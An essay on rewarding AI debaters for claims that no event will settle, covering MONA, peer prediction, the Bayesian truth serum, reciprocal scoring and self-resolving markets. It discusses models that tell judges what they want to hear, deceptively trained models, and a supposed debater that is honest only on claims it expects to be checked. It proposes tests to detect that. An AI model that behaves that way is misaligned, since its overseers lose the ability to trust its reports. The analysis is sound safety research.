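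Farquhar and colleagues accept that approving each step means relying on the judge's decisions again, including his mistakes. Under MONA, a model still gains by making the overseer think well of its current action, so the method doesn't stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear. Liang and colleagues show how much damage that can do even in a single conversation about televisions. Farquhar and colleagues would deal with it separately, through better oversight of single steps. Debate is meant to provide such oversight, but the problem arose in the first place because the judge of a debate can be wrong.

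Approval also excludes good ideas that the judge can't recognise. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, and they don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly detect and correct. A judge might likewise reject a correct but unpopular forecast, such as the one in March that the drug would fail.

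Even a competent judge can't always tell good forecasts from bad ones by checking the steps in their reasoning. A judge who approved Le Verrier's reasoning about Neptune should also have approved his reasoning about Vulcan. The same judge would have marked Mendeleev down for the unexplained change that made his figure for gallium more accurate.

A developer could try to improve the judge's standards by studying which kinds of reasoning did well on questions that have already resolved. This would still meet MONA's condition that approval not depend on the consequences of the debater's own actions, and it would give the judge some protection against his own prejudices. But the developer would again be assuming that reasoning that works over months also works over decades, and the tournament has so far provided no evidence for that.

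## Rewards for claims that no event will settle

A developer who stores a forecast about 2036 can check it in 2036. But debaters also make claims that no event will settle within any useful time. For example, one might claim that a drug would have passed its trial at a higher dose, or that three more months of life aren't worth a year of nausea. Economists have designed ways to pay people for claims like these by comparing their answers with one another instead of with an outcome.

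### Why some claims stay open

| Cause | Example | Would better wording help? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "The drug would have passed at a higher dose." | Sometimes, because a new trial could test the higher dose |
| Too distant | "The drug will not harm the patients' grandchildren." | Sometimes, if an earlier event bears on the same dispute |
| Too vague | "The drug is promising." | Usually |
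| Value | "Three more months of life aren't worth a year of nausea." | Only for the factual parts |

A claim about what would have happened becomes a forecast if someone can repeat the event. In a randomised trial, the placebo group shows roughly how the treated patients would have done, on average, without the drug. Single historical events allow no such comparison. One example, from *Self-resolving information markets* (2018) by Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, is the claim that Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 election if Russia had not interfered.

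Traders can bet on what will happen if a condition is met, and get their money back if it isn't, but this works only while the condition is still possible. Even then, the price may not measure the condition's effect. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market on death rates with and without a health programme. If politicians adopt the programme only when many people are already dying, traders will correctly expect more deaths with the programme, even if it saves lives.

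Some distant events would also prevent payment for forecasting them. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of an expert whom a firm will pay next quarter for forecasting whether it will go bankrupt. She collects nothing if it goes bankrupt, so her best strategy is to report the risk as zero. A forecast of human extinction has the same problem, however it is worded.

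Vagueness is the easiest fault to repair, because a debater that calls a drug "promising" can replace the word with a measure, a date and a source. If the debater can't name any result that would make the drug unpromising, the judge learns little about the drug from the claim.

Better wording can separate the facts in a question of value from the value judgment. A study could establish how many months patients gain, how bad the nausea is, and how many of them would choose the treatment again, but not that their preference should decide the matter.

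### Paying for agreement, and for prediction

The simplest reward that doesn't depend on an outcome goes to people whose answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used this method in a computer game in which two players labelled the same picture. Lehmann illustrates the flaw with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know it. A debater trained this way would learn to withhold knowledge that few others have.

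Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 to fix this. It pays a person according to how well her answer predicts someone else's, even if the two answers differ.

Suppose two reviewers separately read an argument about the drug and call it sound or flawed. The developer knows from earlier reviews that the second reviewer says "sound" 80% of the time when the first says "sound", and 60% of the time when the first says "flawed". He asks the first reviewer only for her verdict, converts it into an 80% or 60% forecast that the second will say "sound", and scores that forecast by the Brier rule.

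If a reviewer has found a flaw, a reward for agreement would tempt her to say "sound", since that has a 60% chance of matching the other reviewer's answer. Under peer prediction, her expected reward is −0.24 for saying "flawed" and −0.28 for saying "sound", so she does better by reporting the flaw even though she expects the other reviewer to disagree.

The developer has to know those percentages in advance, which is hard for a new kind of argument. The reviewers could also receive a higher reward by not reading. If both always say "sound", each receives −0.04, compared with an average of −0.18 for honest work. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because neither reviewer gains by being the only one to change, and the developer learns nothing.

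*Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* describes a simpler version that uses a market. Peker lets each person buy or sell one share, which is worth the proportion of people who answer "yes". Its price is the proportion expected beforehand. Someone whose own answer is "yes" has a reason to expect more "yes" answers than the price implies, so she buys. In an online experiment, this made people more likely to admit to stigmatised behaviour that they could safely have denied.

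### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a payment that doesn't require the developer to know any percentages. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts how many people will give each answer. Her payment is

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

where $k$ is her answer, $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave it, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is her own prediction for answer $j$. The first term rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second penalises her for predicting the shares badly.

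Suppose we ask ten doctors whether three more months of life are worth a year of nausea. Four say yes, and each predicts that 40% will say yes. Six say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Mean prediction | For the answer | For the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| No | 60% | 71% | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

The minority earns more because "yes" was more common than the doctors as a group expected. People can expect to earn more by answering honestly because their own opinion is some evidence of what others think. Those who hold an opinion therefore tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than those who don't, and each expects the group to underestimate it. Prelec proved that honest answers form an equilibrium if there are many respondents who all started from the same beliefs.

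The payment reveals what the doctors think, but it cannot correct them if they are wrong about how bad the nausea is. On a question of value, their honest opinions may be the most the developer can get.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 such schemes and concludes that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. One reason is that people rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. That matters less for a language model, because training changes the model without requiring any understanding of the formula. But training may lead a group of models to an uninformative equilibrium, which Prelec's proof does not rule out.

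### Predicting a better panel

Reciprocal scoring is easier to explain. The organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups and pays each group's members according to how close their median forecast is to another group's. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that if every group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to converge on.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three conditions for ten forecasting tasks. People who expected to be paid for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters were as accurate as people scored against the outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, the researchers used the method to estimate how various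 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, which depends partly on what would have happened without those policies.

Lehmann points out that the first study had participants match superforecasters instead of testing two ordinary groups predicting each other. The participants may have regarded the superforecasters as a good stand-in for the truth, so the result is encouraging where a trustworthy panel exists but provides little evidence about fields in which the best-known experts are mistaken.

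The method could also reward arguments. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict which explanations the others will find insightful. A debater trained on that score would learn what persuades a panel, so the reward would be close to the verdict-based one that later outcomes were meant to correct.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues try to choose the person who stands in for the truth more carefully. Their market works as follows:

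1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each takes part once, sees every earlier forecast, combines them with what he knows and states a new probability.
2. After each forecast, a random draw closes the market with probability $\alpha$.
3. The last $k$ forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Each of the others receives a payment for moving the forecast towards the final one.

If $r$ is the final probability, $q_t$ the forecaster's and $q_{t-1}$ the one before it, he receives

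$$r\log\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}$$

This is Hanson's market scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. The reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, which measures how badly the market's probabilities fit the final forecast. Suppose the market gives a 20% probability that the drug affects later generations, and a forecaster raises it to 45%. He gains 0.34 if the final forecast is 60% and loses 0.14 if it is back at 20%.

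The flat fee prevents a forecaster from improving his score by misleading the next person in line. In one of the paper's examples, the market stands at 50%, and the first forecaster's private information could move his estimate to either 49% or 99%. It moves him to 49%. The second forecaster knows almost nothing, so he will repeat whatever he hears. If the first says 49%, both end up near 49% and his score is −0.69. If he says 99%, both end up near 99% and his score is about −0.06, because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones that agree.

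Forecasters much later in the line have more information of their own, which dilutes the lie. The paper proves that the false report can shift the first forecaster's expectation of the final forecast away from his own belief by at most

$$\frac{1-2\eta}{4\eta(1-\eta)}\,(1-\delta)^k$$

Here $\eta$ is the smallest probability that any piece of private information can have, and $\delta$ measures how informative the least informed person is. If everyone has one private yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, 45 later forecasters are enough to keep the shift below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula gives 149.

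An operator who wants to pay 20 forecasters on average, with $k$ at 45, would set $\alpha$ to 1/65, and no forecaster would then know whether they were near the end.

The main theorem states that honest forecasting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if $k$ is large enough. Each forecaster expects the most from stating what he believes, provided that he thinks everyone else is honest too. The proof needs five assumptions:

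- Everyone reasons perfectly, cares only about the average payment, and knows that the others do too.
- They all started with the same beliefs about how the evidence relates to the answer.
- Different pieces of private information lead to different probabilities, so a forecast reveals what the forecaster knew.
- Given the true answer, each person's information is independent of everyone else's.
- Everyone knows at least a little, and nobody has information that is close to conclusive.

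According to Srinivasan and colleagues, only the last is new, and theorists of ordinary prediction markets also need the others. But when the others fail in an ordinary market, the outcome can correct it.

The market still has equilibria in which the forecasts carry no information. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody gains by changing it. However, every forecaster whose reward is set by the formula, except possibly the first, then receives zero, which is less than they would expect from honest forecasting. This is an improvement on the case of the two reviewers, who could gain by always saying "sound".

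### Who can move the final forecast

In an ordinary market, someone who pushes the price away from the truth loses money to whoever corrects it. In a market that pays out at its own closing price, the trader who corrects it may never earn anything. A manipulator who holds the price up until the close makes his own forecast right, so informed traders who expect him to succeed have an incentive to trade in the same direction.

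Random closing makes this harder, since he can't wait for the last minute. If 10 of 100 forecasters work together and arrive at random, one of them will be last about 10% of the time. They can also mislead the honest forecasters. In the theorem, each forecaster takes any believable report as honest. With clues that are right 70% of the time, five false reports in a row would move the forecast from 50% to nearly 99%, and undoing that would take about a dozen honest forecasters on average. The proof covers one person who lies alone, not a group.

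Srinivasan and colleagues suggest putting $k$ trusted forecasters at the end, or averaging several final forecasts so that one uninformed person matters less. They also consider running two separate markets on the same question and using each to settle the other. Trusted forecasters seem the strongest protection, but a developer who has enough of them could ask them directly. The researchers have not tested their market on people and call such tests the most important next step.

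Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested a simpler self-settling market in 2018, with six people and ten questions about the probability of drawing a black ball from an urn. In every round, three people traded in a market that paid according to the real proportion of black balls, and the other three traded in one that paid according to its own closing price. The traders received five random draws from the urn, a minute apart, and didn't know when trading would stop.

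The researchers expected people to take the question at face value, because nothing else was obvious enough for everyone to coordinate on. The results fit that expectation. The two closing prices differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The mean squared error was 0.012 in the self-settling markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Nearly all of that difference came from one round, in which an ordinary market closed at 72% when the true figure was 28%. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014.

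Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that ten rounds are too few to show that the two kinds of market generally behave alike. They also told traders that the closing price represented the market's judgment of the probability, which may have encouraged sincere trading. Nobody tried to manipulate the price, and the traders had no professional stake in a theory about the urn.

### Peer prediction for language models

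Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question, and a small model, the "expert", estimates how likely each answer is. If $A_s$ is the answer to be scored and $A_t$ is another model's answer, the score is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

which measures how much reading the first answer helps the expert predict the second. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right.

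The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters did. In a separate test, AI judges did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive answers when the answering models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

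Qiu and colleagues explain this result by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone hardly needs a witness, so an honest witness and a liar affect his predictions about equally. But if he can't, he relies on the witness, and a lie makes his predictions visibly worse.

The method worked better in some subjects than others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.66 in science and technical subjects overall. It was 0.33 across all other subjects, including 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Unresolvable disputes probably resemble the humanities more than mathematics. All the test questions also had known answers, which the researchers withheld from training but used to measure success.

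The method can also fail when most of the models are deceptive. The researchers tested this with two experts. With the larger one, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones whenever at least two of the four models were deceptive. With the smaller one, honest answers still scored higher when the models were evenly divided, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Would Wegener have been paid?

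Alfred Wegener is a hard case for all these schemes, because he was right and most of his peers disagreed with him. Suppose that in 1925 he puts the probability that the continents have moved at 80%, and nearly all geologists put it at about 5%. The claim could be resolved in principle, but the Atlantic widens by only a few centimetres a year, and nobody could measure that at the time.

| Method | Who stands in for the truth | What Wegener receives |
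|---|---|---|
| Payment for agreement | Another geologist | Almost nothing, unless he hides his view |
| Peer prediction | Another geologist | Usually a little less than an opponent of drift |
| Bayesian truth serum | All geologists and their predictions | A bonus only if drift has more supporters than they expect |
| Reciprocal scoring | A panel of leading geologists | The most if he says 5% |
| Self-resolving market | The final forecaster | −1.34 if the final forecast is 5%, 2.56 if it is 95% |

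The truth serum comes closest to helping him in 1925. If 10% of geologists privately accepted drift while the profession expected 5%, his answer would earn 0.69. If 5% accepted it while the profession expected 10%, because everyone had heard of Wegener, he would lose 0.69. His score depends on how many geologists privately agree with him compared with how many the profession expects, regardless of whether drift is true.

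Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, he could also earn some reward by describing his opponents' objections carefully, since that would help an expert predict what those opponents would write. This would reward him for knowing his critics, and a geologist who rejected drift could earn the same reward just as easily.

In the self-resolving market, raising the forecast from 5% to 80% is worthwhile for Wegener only if he expects the final forecast to be above 36%. His reward therefore depends on when the market closes. He would have lost money if it had closed after another hundred forecasts, all made in 1925, but earned a large reward if it had closed in the late 1960s, long after his death.

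The theorem assumes that a later forecaster is better informed. Another hundred geologists in 1925 would have had more opinions to read but few new observations of their own. They had learned from the same textbooks, so their information wasn't independent. They also disagreed with Wegener about what the matching fossils and coastlines meant, so they didn't start from the same beliefs. They would have discounted his 80% instead of treating it as evidence. Later geologists eventually became better judges because they had new data, especially from the ocean floor. A self-resolving market could have rewarded Wegener by waiting for that data, but then the reward would have been delayed.

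### When the models have read the same books

This problem is likely to be worse with language models. If five experts each make an independent mistake 20% of the time, they will all be wrong on about one question in 3,000. That rises to one in five for models that all learned their answers from the same page, if the page is wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will look no different from the experts'.

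Popular accounts, for instance, say Mendeleev won the Davy Medal for predicting new elements, but the citation doesn't mention those predictions. Suppose one model has learned the reason for the medal from the citation, while four others repeat the popular account. The first model's answer helps least in predicting the other models' answers. Peer prediction encourages models to report honestly what they have absorbed, and the four are doing that, even though what they absorbed is wrong.

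Adding more copies doesn't help, because 45 copies that read the same page provide no more evidence than one. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for models that start from different beliefs, provided that the pool of models is large and representative. The theorem shows that honest answers are close to an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that the whole pool shares. They also got similar results with models from three different developers, which reduces the worry that the method only detects agreement between copies of one model. But those developers may have trained their models on many of the same web pages.

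A better stand-in for the truth would use information that the debaters don't have. A developer could compare their answers with those of a model that has a later knowledge cutoff, or of a researcher who has just run a relevant experiment. As in the example of the 1960s geologist, this works only on questions where somebody has learned something since the debaters' knowledge cutoff.

### Rewarding only what events can settle

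A developer could instead train debaters only on claims that events will settle, and hope that honesty carries over to other claims.

Lehmann gives this some support by pointing out that multiplying a proper score by a constant doesn't change which forecast earns the most. A forecaster who faces only a small chance of a check therefore still does best to be honest. For example, if she forecasts whether ten studies will replicate and researchers will repeat only one, she has a reason to be honest about all ten as long as she can't tell which one it will be. But the fewer claims that resolve, the more debates the developer needs. If only 5% ever resolve, 400 scored forecasts require 8,000 debates.

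The argument fails once the judge's verdict also counts. If the verdict makes up 10% of the reward, a debater can gain by exaggerating by up to 33 points, even when the developer checks every claim. With a 5% chance of a check, the debater would gain from any exaggeration that won the debate. The developer could restore the 33-point limit by making the outcome reward 20 times as large whenever a check happens, but this would make training much noisier. It also wouldn't work, however large the multiplier, for a claim that the debater knows nobody will check.

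Debaters could easily learn to recognize claims that no event will settle. A forecast with a date, a number and a public registry will be checked, whereas most counterfactuals and questions of value can be recognized by words like "would have" and "should". Training could therefore produce a debater that is careful about November's trial and says whatever persuades the judge about everything else. Its excellent forecasting record might then lead the judge to trust it on the claims where he shouldn't.

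Existing evidence can't rule this out. OpenForecaster's better calibration extended to exam questions, but a model can easily recognise that an exam question has a right answer.

A stronger test would use claims that look uncheckable to the debater but that the developer can check. In a computer simulation of an epidemic, for example, the developer can return to a saved point, close the schools a week earlier and see what would have happened. The debaters would argue about the effect of closing earlier without learning that anyone could rerun the simulation. If debaters trained on real outcomes were better calibrated on such claims than debaters trained on verdicts, that would be evidence that honesty carries over to claims that seem uncheckable. The developer would have to keep these claims out of training, or the next model might learn to recognise them.

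It would also help to show the debater the same claim in two separate sessions, with and without a note that a registry will publish the answer. If the debater's honesty carries over to claims whose answers won't be published, it should state the same probability both times. If its answers typically vary by 20 points for other reasons, 64 pairs would be enough to detect an average shift of 5 points. A debater that was consistently more confident without the note would have learned which claims the developer checks.

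Neither test can settle whether three months of life are worth a year of nausea. A developer can check a debater's claims about the months and the nausea, and penalise it for errors. For the rest of the argument, the developer still has only somebody's opinion to base the reward on.
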